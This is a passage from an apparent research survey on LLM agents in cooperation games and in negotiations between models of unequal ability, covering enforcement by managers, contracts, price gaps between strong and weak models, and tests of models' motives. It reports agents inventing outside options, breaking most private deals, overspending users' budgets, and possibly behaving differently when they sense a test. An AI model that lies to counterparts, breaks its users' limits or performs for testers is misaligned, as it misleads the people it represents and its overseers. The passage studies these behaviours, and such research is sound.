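| Gemini | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
| Grok | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen | 0% (0.0) | 62% (5.7) |

Grok reached 95% with messages alone, so the manager can account for only the last five points. Qwen reached 62% without a manager, which is within its range with one.

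The cooperation rate also doesn't measure how much a model contributes, because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation. GPT-4o scored 100% while contributing half of its tokens, and Claude scored 100% both when it gave 10 tokens and when it gave almost 20.

The results also vary considerably between experiments. Without messages or a manager, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97% of the time, respectively. Each condition had two to five trials, and the paper reports no measure of variation. Since Gemini's rate differed by about 40 points under the same rules, many of the smaller differences between conditions could be noise.

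Groups that mixed five of the six models are a better test, because they could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every mixture cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the mixture that excluded Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the five that included it cooperated only 80.5% to 90% of the time. In every unmanaged group that contained both Grok and Qwen, those two agents' contributions declined towards zero by round 20. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, by contrast, cooperated 99.5% of the time without a manager. Enforcement therefore seems to have mattered most when a group had more than one likely defector, though the unmanaged groups had only two trials each.

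The managers may not have needed to use their power. In six further pairings, a permanent manager of one model supervised four workers of another, and no fines or rewards were recorded. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Workers may have cooperated because of the threat of fines, a persuasive message or a good example, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The manager's identity affected how much the workers gave. Claude workers contributed 19.9 tokens under a Grok manager and 10.0 under a Qwen manager, although their cooperation rate was 100% under both.

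Giving every player the power to punish has been less successful with models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let each of four agents pay to punish the others after seeing their contributions. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32. The amount an agent punished was almost unrelated to the amount of punishment it had received in the previous round. The Hierarchical Game used different models and prompts, so the contrast is only weak evidence that a single enforcer works better.

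### Paying and replacing the manager

*When Transparency Backfires* (2026), which studies a leader whose budget for fines can vary, warns that enforcement may fail if the leader can profit privately from the agents it governs. The Hierarchical Game tests a milder incentive by paying its elected manager 5 extra tokens a round. The following table counts private offers of deals per 100 agent-rounds, where one agent playing one round is one agent-round:

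| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* presents this deal-making as trading favours for votes and compares it to corruption. Some offers fit that description, such as when a Claude candidate asked for a vote and promised to reward cooperators. But the automatic classification also counted Qwen's offer to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent did the same, which is ordinary reciprocity. Nobody checked the classification against human judgement. Groups with a Claude manager earned more than any others when the job was paid, so frequent deal-making didn't prevent cooperation. However, the agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

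Elections took place every five rounds. In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, with the job passing between Grok and Claude. Managers could vote for themselves, and the votes against them often split among several challengers.

The paper treats this as a failure of democratic control, but re-election is a problem only if a better candidate is available. In a group of five copies of one model, a challenger is unlikely to manage very differently, and most of these groups were already cooperating. A stronger test would be to give one candidate a record of unfair fines and see whether the others vote it out.

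Making enforcement less visible had a small effect on honesty. When everyone could see the manager's fines and the reasons for them, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never contributed much less than they had promised. When a fined player didn't know who had fined it or why, they fell well short of their promises in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of cases, respectively. Qwen's rate was about 21% in both conditions.

### Agreements without a ruler

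A group can also protect cooperation through rules that bind everyone, without giving one member special powers. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing this:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a continuation probability δ of 0.8.
- Reputation: players change partners each round but see a record of what their new partner has done. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
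- Mediation: each player can let a mediator choose its move. Everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance, and the plan can depend on who else has delegated.
- Contracts: players agree to payments between themselves that depend on what each one does.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own total points.

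Three of the four games were symmetric: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. Only the trust game had unequal roles. Its payoffs were as follows, with the investor's first:

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Investor invests more | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Investor holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

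The investor has no reason to hold back from a trustee who shares, but the trustee is tempted to defect against an investor who cooperates. So only the trustee's retaliation threshold matters. It is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 0.625, so the experiment's δ of 0.8 is high enough for retaliation to sustain cooperation.

A contract can remove the same temptation in a single round. After a full investment, the trustee earns 20 by keeping the money and 10 by sharing it. If the contract makes the trustee pay the investor 11 whenever it keeps the money, keeping it earns only 9, so the trustee shares and the investor can safely invest.

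The next table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Method | All four games | Trust game only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.78 |

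Contracts did best overall, but repetition did best in the trust game, the only game with unequal roles, possibly because a contract is harder to write when the players need different incentives. In that game, Claude's proposed contracts made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models' contracts. Contracts succeeded much more often in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods game. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only one unequal game and three repetitions of each pairing.

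Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common. The population's payoffs rose almost to the level of full cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without any of these methods, the same selection lowered payoffs further.

Contracts also affected how the gains were divided. In the trust game, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 10.9 under contracts, more than the 10 each player gets from cooperation, while Qwen averaged 6.1. These averages combine both roles, so the difference reflects how well the models handled the contracts rather than which role they played.

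None of the games in *CoopEval* has a player like Borah's king, but a contract could work in Borah's game too. A king gains only about 8 cents in a round from each dollar it takes instead of leaving. If every agent had to pay the others 10 cents for each dollar it took, even a king that considered only the current round would do best by taking nothing. The king would also have a selfish reason to agree, since each player earns 10 in a single round if everyone takes what they can, and 30 if nobody takes anything. But the king would have to accept the contract before the peasants moved, because once they had left the pool full, it could earn 40 by refusing.

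## Negotiations between agents of unequal ability or leverage

An agent has more choices in a negotiation than in a game with fixed moves. It must choose an opening offer, how fast to concede and when to walk away, so a more capable model may do better even if the rules favour neither side. The bargaining solutions of Nash and Rubinstein assume that both players calculate perfectly, so only outside options, patience and the order of offers can favour one of them. Among LLM agents, however, the more capable model often gets a better price, and an agent in a stronger position often gets less than the theory predicts.

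### Price gaps between strong and weak models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, nine models haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under all seven of these pairings:

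| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The last three rows show falls in the sale price, though the paper describes them as lost seller earnings. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the cost stays the same. If an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $70, a 6% discount cuts the profit from $30 to $24, and a 17% discount cuts it to $13. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the houses dominate the last column.

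The seller's model also mattered more in the wider experiment. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, average discounts varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, they varied by only 2.6 points across buyer models. The second figure may understate the differences between buyers, since a seller that concedes to everyone makes it hard to distinguish good buyers from weak ones.

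A high price per sale didn't guarantee a high total profit. GPT-4o mini had the best margins but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and number of deals, and made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

The weaker models also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 went over budget in 2% to 3% of cases and sold below cost in under 1%. The experiment made such failures easy because the lowest of its five budgets was 80% of the wholesale cost. At that budget, no price could satisfy both sides, and the right response was to walk away. Some weak buyers instead kept bargaining until the 30-round cap. Breaking a user's limit is worse than getting a poor share of the surplus, since the user would have been better off with no deal.

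Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Nash's bargaining solution also predicts a higher price for buyers with larger budgets, if the budget is the most the buyer would willingly pay and the seller knows it. But here the budget was private, and the prompt told buyers not to reveal it unless necessary. Users with more money got worse deals only because of how their agents handled the budget. Some agents revealed it as soon as the seller asked, and the seller then moved its offers towards that figure, occasionally above the retail price. Others accepted the first price within the budget.

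### A larger total, divided less evenly

Zhang and colleagues studied three games in which better bargaining can also increase the total surplus, whereas haggling over a price only divides a fixed one. The games involved allocating items, negotiating a treaty and choosing which shared projects to fund. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in groups of up to ten agents. They measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating calculated from people's votes between pairs of model answers.

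Zhang and colleagues' exploitation index compares the stronger agent's payoff to a fairness baseline. The baseline is Nash's bargaining solution in the item and treaty games. For shared projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays according to how much it values the project. Lindahl cost sharing is close to the standard by which a small ally counts as exploiting a large one in Olson and Zeckhauser's model.

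Joint efficiency and the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones both rose with capability, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models. A weaker agent can therefore gain or lose from having a stronger partner. Suppose two weak agents would create a surplus of 60 and get 30 each, and replacing one with a stronger agent raises the surplus to 80. If Nash's solution gives each agent 40, the stronger agent exploits its partner by that baseline whenever it takes more than 40. The weaker agent still gains if its partner takes 45, because it gets 35 instead of 30, but it loses if its partner takes 55 and leaves it 25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

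The results also depended on the game. An earlier version of the study found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, while agents funding shared projects had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. The later version found that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. These findings are hard to reconcile, so the ranking of the games is less certain than the overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that greater capability stopped bringing steady gains under intense competition, and that giving a model more tokens for reasoning didn't reliably improve its results.

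A model can be good at claiming a share of the surplus without being good at creating it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases from an MBA negotiation course. In a job-offer case with several terms to settle, it measured the total surplus, on a normalised scale, when two copies of a model negotiated with each other. Pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874, GPT-5 averaged 0.960 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800. When the researchers added software that made each agent track the other side's preferences and plan each round, Opus rose to 0.903 but GPT-5 only to 0.970, so some of the gap came from abilities that software outside the model could supply.

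Opus 4.5 was nevertheless the stronger negotiator in Project Deal, where each deal mostly concerned a single price. A general capability ranking is therefore only a rough guide to which agent has the advantage. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) finds that larger models are not reliably better at strategy and that their competence varies from game to game. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) concludes that improving general capability doesn't guarantee rational or fair negotiations.

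### Advantages described in words

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had the same model play both buyer and seller in a house sale, with one side in a better position. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so splitting the $10,000 surplus equally meant a price of $230,000. People who had played the basic version settled at a median of $230,000.

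The researchers then changed the story in the prompt. A strong seller had several interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak seller had to sell during a recession. A strong buyer had similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had a growing family in an apartment and no other leads. The table shows median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompt also described the house and recent sales nearby:

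| Scenario | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini reached the same price in all four scenarios. GPT-4.1 mini responded sensibly to the buyer's position but not to the seller's. The price between two o4-mini agents moved the wrong way, ending $8,700 higher when the seller was weak than when it was strong.

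The prompts account for some of this. A seller with a real offer of $232,000 from someone else should refuse anything lower. But the limits stayed at $225,000 and $235,000 in every scenario, so Nash's solution still gives $230,000. Time pressure should matter in Rubinstein's model, but the prompts gave no cost of delay. The prompts also set a target of $225,000 for both strong and weak buyers, so a buyer that opened there was following instructions.

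The models' failure to respond to the stories is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The human data also come from the basic version, so there is no human comparison for the unequal scenarios. The many prices at one end of the range and the reversed response of o4-mini are harder to excuse. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models.

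Some agents claimed advantages they didn't have. In the basic version, o4-mini invented an outside option 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Zhu and colleagues measured all kinds of lying and found rates from under 10% for some xAI models to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. If agents often invent alternatives, others are less likely to believe an agent that has a real one.

### Advantages stated as numbers

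Models do respond to an advantage when it is a number that both sides know. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who resells the goods. A contract set the quantity and the total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make and retailed for $60, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (80 units on average) or low (40). The agents alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Each agent knew both players' discount factors (δ), which measure patience.

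In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of itself. The theoretical benchmark extends Rubinstein's bargaining model to a buyer with private information.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share with LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The more patient side got a larger share, as the theory predicts, but the agents' shares moved by only 31 percentage points, compared with 78 for the benchmark. All nine models split more equally than the theory predicts.

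Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. However, the factors in that calculation explain only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The calculation also leaves out which company made the model.

The order of offers mattered even less than patience. If both players knew the demand, Rubinstein's formula would give a buyer who proposed first about 8 percentage points more, on average, across the experiment's four pairs of δ. LLM buyers got 54.1% when they proposed first and 52.8% when they went second.

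The agents made partial use of private information. A buyer expecting high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, since the seller will then ask for less. Buyers expecting high demand showed this strategy in about 14% of their classified turns, compared with 1% for buyers with low demand. But they did it least when impatient, the opposite of what the benchmark predicts. Sellers who made the first offer typically proposed about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels, instead of designing offers to reveal which kind of buyer they faced.

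A company can put any δ in its agent's prompt, however much delay hurts the company. Liang and Xu therefore treat patience as a setting that can improve a negotiator's results. The experiment made this setting credible by telling both agents both δ values. In a market, a seller would have no reason to believe a buyer who merely said it could wait. If both companies choose a high δ, the advantage cancels out and negotiations take longer. They averaged 3.4 rounds when both agents had a δ of 0.9 and 2.6 to 2.8 when one had a δ of 0.4.

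### Ability, role and provider

In the same study, each provider's flagship model captured an average of 98.9% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. In 19.2% of their negotiations, agents in the weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side. Most of these contracts came from the two models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The flagships never agreed to such a contract when they negotiated with copies of themselves, and did so in only 3 of 1,440 negotiations with each other.

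The flagships also took longer to agree. With the δ values applied to each round of delay, the flagships captured 65.3% of the surplus and the weakest tier 65.4%. Whether greater capability created value therefore depends on whether delay reduces the surplus as much as the δ values imply. A round between two LLM agents takes seconds, so the undiscounted figures may be more relevant unless people have to approve each offer.

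To test unequal ability directly, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5 mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got more in either role. Upgrading the seller shifted the split by an average of about 10.6 percentage points, and upgrading the buyer shifted it by 6.6. The seller's model also mattered more in the consumer negotiations. GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller, which suggests that some of its advantage came from refusing offers that GPT-5 mini would have accepted.

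Models from different companies didn't fit a single ranking. When the three flagships negotiated with each other, their average shares were as follows:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller. When it negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus. A company satisfied with the model for purchasing might lose heavily by also using it for sales.

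Gemini 3 Pro often began by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. That opening had little net effect against a copy that did the same, but it worked well against opponents that made softer counteroffers. The experiment can't distinguish among the many ways each provider's training could have produced these differences. It also used only one set of prompts and included no Claude models.

### Knowing what the other side wants

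An agent's final share doesn't show how it bargained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people and LLM agents gained similar amounts in a chip-trading game (59% and 62% of the available surplus), although GPT-4o's strategies differed substantially from people's. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, followed negotiations turn by turn to see whether agents used an information advantage.

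Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each agent had its own private priorities. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of what the other cared about. The payoffs run from 0, an agent's walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
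|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is about 1.7 and could be chance. Being informed gave the buyer no clear benefit either. Cosentino and colleagues argue that a strategic agent would use this information to push its partner down to the minimum it would accept. That standard is demanding because the partner can also hold out for more, but an informed seller should at least match an uninformed one, since it can ignore what it knows.

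The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning identified most of the other side's main priorities by the middle of the negotiation. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a truck can agree to it in return for a higher price, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything back. Final prices differed by less than $1,000 between sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior and sellers who got their way. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either agent cared about price.

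Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before every offer, to name something it would give and something it wanted in return. With both agents informed, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Planning software had helped the weaker models in *PieArena*, but that software recorded the other side's preferences and set goals for each round. The template here covered only a single trade, so it didn't help an agent connect one offer to the next.

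The earlier *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) reported more favourable results, finding that lightly prompted models qualitatively matched theoretical predictions. According to Cosentino and colleagues, those models also exploited private information, but they were bargaining over a single price. An agent that knows the other side would pay more can simply ask for a higher price, but an agent negotiating ten terms has to work out which concessions to exchange.

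### Project Deal

In Project Deal, the agents negotiated over things that people owned. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel in December 2025. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

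Participants exchanged goods according to only one market, in which every agent was Opus. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody learned which market was real until after the survey, so participants had reason to take all four seriously, but no one lost money in practice by having Haiku. The table compares the two models:

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
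| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each price effect is about a fifth of the median. Adding the two effects suggests that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get $5.13 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. Each person therefore has a reason to upgrade, but the effects almost cancel when both sides have the same model, so prices would change little if everyone upgraded.

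The additional deals could mean that Opus found worthwhile trades that Haiku missed, or that Opus users got items that Haiku users also wanted. The published totals don't show which. The real market, which was all Opus, had 186 deals. The other three averaged about 199, but that average includes a second all-Opus market.

The price estimates control for an item's quality by comparing the same item across markets, but they don't fully control for whom each agent chose to deal with. Anthropic notes that the figures may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was better at finding good opportunities. Whether an advantage came from bargaining or from finding opportunities makes little difference to the user.

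Participants didn't appear to notice the gap. On a fairness scale where 4 was fair and each end meant unfair to one of the parties, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, deals that favoured Opus sellers and deals that favoured Opus buyers would cancel out in this average. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This split is consistent with chance, but the group was too small to rule out a moderate preference.

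People could plausibly miss a difference of this size, since someone who sells a lamp for $10 doesn't see that another agent would have got $13 for it. Judging the deal fair may even be reasonable, because both sides can gain from a sale at either price.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference largely disappeared once Anthropic accounted for these higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between these results and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's characteristics and prompts affect how well their agents perform.

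The participants were volunteers from one company's San Francisco office, trading inexpensive belongings with colleagues. Some asked their agents to be nice. The price gap could be larger when a business negotiates with strangers, because it would have more to gain from pressing an advantage and less reason to worry about its reputation with them. The gap could also be smaller if sellers posted fixed prices or buyers could easily compare offers.

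### Later markets

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September with a more controlled market, in which employees at six offices traded books. Each participant talked briefly with Claude about reading and ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent understood that person's taste. The agent ordered pairs of books correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

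Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. But the market's main shortcoming was that the agents had too little information about the people they represented and what those people wanted, which better negotiating can't make up for.

Neither market involved strangers, but a later experiment would. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registers a randomised experiment on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, in which participants act as buyers and negotiate with real sellers. The conditions differ in whether AI supplies information or a strategy and in how involved the person stays. The experiment would test AI assistance in negotiations with sellers who have no connection to the researchers, but it doesn't set a strong agent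 against a weak one.

### Why ability can matter where position does not

One of Nash's conditions is that players in identical positions get identical payoffs, which rules out any effect of skill. A standard extension drops this condition and gives the players different weights. It chooses the agreement that maximises

(player 1's gain)^β × (player 2's gain)^(1 − β)

When the players are dividing money, player 1 gets a fraction β of the surplus. Setting β to one half restores the original solution.

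The extension can describe the results but not predict them. In the supply-chain game, GPT-5.2 got 52% of the surplus when buying from GPT-5 mini and 65% when selling to it, so a single β for its greater skill can't account for both shares. Some of the difference comes from the experiment's δ values, which favoured sellers overall. Averaged over those values and both orders of play, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer about 43%. When OpenAI's models negotiated with themselves, the buyer's share was close to this, averaging 40%. For Qwen's models it averaged 70%. Patience can't explain this because the δ values favoured sellers, and a difference in skill can't because both sides used the same model.

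Skill can matter more than position because a strong position has no effect until an agent acts on it. The agent must recognise the advantage, work out what it is worth and refuse offers it would otherwise accept. The informed car sellers failed to refuse such offers. Agents told both players' δ values had less to work out, which may be why they responded to patience while the house sellers mostly didn't respond to a recession. The house experiment used older and smaller models on average, but GPT-4o mini took part in both experiments, and patience also affected the division within the weakest tier.

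A more capable agent can get a better deal even without a stronger bargaining position, for example by opening with a more ambitious price. In Project Deal, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and accepted $35.

Leverage can still matter more than ability. In the supply-chain game, the only one of these experiments that varied both, changing which agent was patient shifted the split by about 40 percentage points in the negotiations involving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, while swapping the two models' roles shifted it by 17. Patience had the larger effect even though the agents used only about half of the advantage it offered in theory.

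None of these experiments varied ability and outside options together. A market like Project Deal could vary both by guaranteeing some sellers a set payment for their item if it didn't sell. Nash's solution predicts that raising this guarantee by $4 would raise the sale price by $2, while Rubinstein's model predicts no effect unless the guarantee exceeds what the seller would have got without it. If more capable models are better at using a strong position, Opus sellers should gain more from the guarantee than Haiku sellers. If they are only better at opening high and holding out, both should gain about the same.

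## What play in unequal games reveals about a model

Suppose a language model cooperates in the weaker position and defects in the stronger one. It may be an opportunist that behaves well only when it has to. But at least six explanations could account for such conduct, and they lead to different expectations about what the model will do elsewhere:

- Concern for others: the model gives weight to what the other player gets. Its choice should depend on how much good it can do from its position, and it should still help when the other player can't retaliate.
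- Calculated self-interest: the model cooperates only if defecting would cost it more later. It should defect in both positions when there is no future or no retaliation.
- Imitation of human roles: the model acts as a king or a worker would in the texts it learned from. Its play should change when neutral names replace the labels.
- Misunderstanding: the model misreads the rules or payoffs. Its play may follow the wording or the order of the options, and changes in position or horizon may have the wrong effect.
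- Obedience: the model pursues whatever goal the prompt sets. Its play should change in both positions when the goal changes.
- Awareness of being tested: the model chooses what it thinks the tester wants to see. Its play should depend on how real the situation seems, even if the payoffs stay the same.

### One game, both positions

The unequal donation game can separate many of these explanations. As in the earlier example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 4.5 points if strong or 1.5 if weak. The model plays the strong position in some games and the weak position in others. Its partner is a program that follows grim trigger, and a person receives the program's points, so cooperating helps someone. The model is told all of this.

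A selfish model should cooperate in the strong position only if the continuation probability δ is at least 1/1.5, or 0.67, and in the weak position only if δ is at least 1/4.5, or 0.22. At δ = 0.5, it should therefore cooperate when weak and defect when strong.

Suppose the model values each point for the other player at w points of its own. In a single round, it should cooperate if w times the other player's gain is more than the 1 point it gives up. That requires w above 0.22 in the strong position and above 0.67 in the weak one. A model with w = 0.4 therefore cooperates when strong and defects when weak, because giving up the same point helps the other player more when the model is strong.

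A preference for equal payoffs leads to the opposite choices. Under mutual cooperation, the strong player nets 0.5 and the weak player 3.5. Suppose we subtract half a point from the model's payoff for every point of difference between the two players' payoffs. When the model is strong, cooperating is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and defecting is worth 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. When it is weak, cooperating is worth 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 and defecting is worth 4.5 − 2.75 = 1.75. So a model with this preference also cooperates when weak and defects when strong, even in a single round.

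The table shows what each explanation predicts, with the move in the strong position first (C for cooperate, D for defect). In the last column the game continues but the program always cooperates, so it can't retaliate.

| Explanation | One round | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.8, no retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | D, D | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| Concern for the other player (w = 0.4) | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, D |
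| Dislike of inequality | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| Imitation: the powerful take, the weak comply | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| Misunderstanding: any future is a reason to cooperate | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Obedience to "maximise your own points" | D, D | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| Obedience to "maximise the total" | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Performing well for a tester | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

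Some rows are identical, so telling them apart requires a further test. Neutral names should stop a model from imitating roles but should not remove a dislike of inequality. Another test gives the strong player 3 extra points every round, regardless of the moves. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 3.5 points, so a model that dislikes inequality should start cooperating when it is the strong player. A selfish model should ignore the bonus, because it doesn't change the retaliation threshold.

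Researchers can test whether a model is selfish without being told to be by removing the instruction to maximise its own points. A model that always cooperates is harder to interpret, because it may be following an instruction, performing for the tester or giving the other player a weight above 0.67. Changing the instruction doesn't rule out that the model is performing, because every version of the experiment is still a test.

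Real players may also combine motives. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, found that two or three types of player described their human participants well. Every type gave some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which is a Kantian concern, and also disliked being ahead, being behind, or both. A model that learned from human writing could have a similar mix of motives, which would make the patterns in the table less distinct.

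### What equal positions hide

If each player's cooperation gives the other player 3, swapping the positions changes nothing. A model with w = 0.4, a model that dislikes inequality, a model told to maximise the total and a model performing for a tester would all cooperate in all four conditions. Removing future rounds would still identify a selfish model, but it would not distinguish the other four from each other.

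Changing the payoffs of the equal game does little to distinguish a selfish model from one that cares about the other player, because the benefit a player gives and the benefit it receives are the same number, b. A selfish model cooperates if δ is at least c/b, and a model that cares about the other player cooperates in a single round if w is above c/b. Raising b lowers both thresholds. In the unequal game, more inequality raises the strong player's δ threshold and lowers its w threshold, making cooperation less likely if that player is selfish and more likely if it cares about the other player.

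In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in an ultimatum game, a trust game and a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. GPT-4o was equally likely to play either role. They recorded its choice at every decision point, including what it would do as second mover after the first had cooperated. The second mover can't gain anything later by cooperating, so returning cooperation there can't be calculated self-interest. GPT-4o cooperated more than its own payoffs justified, and its choices changed little when those payoffs changed.

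### Evidence on the explanations

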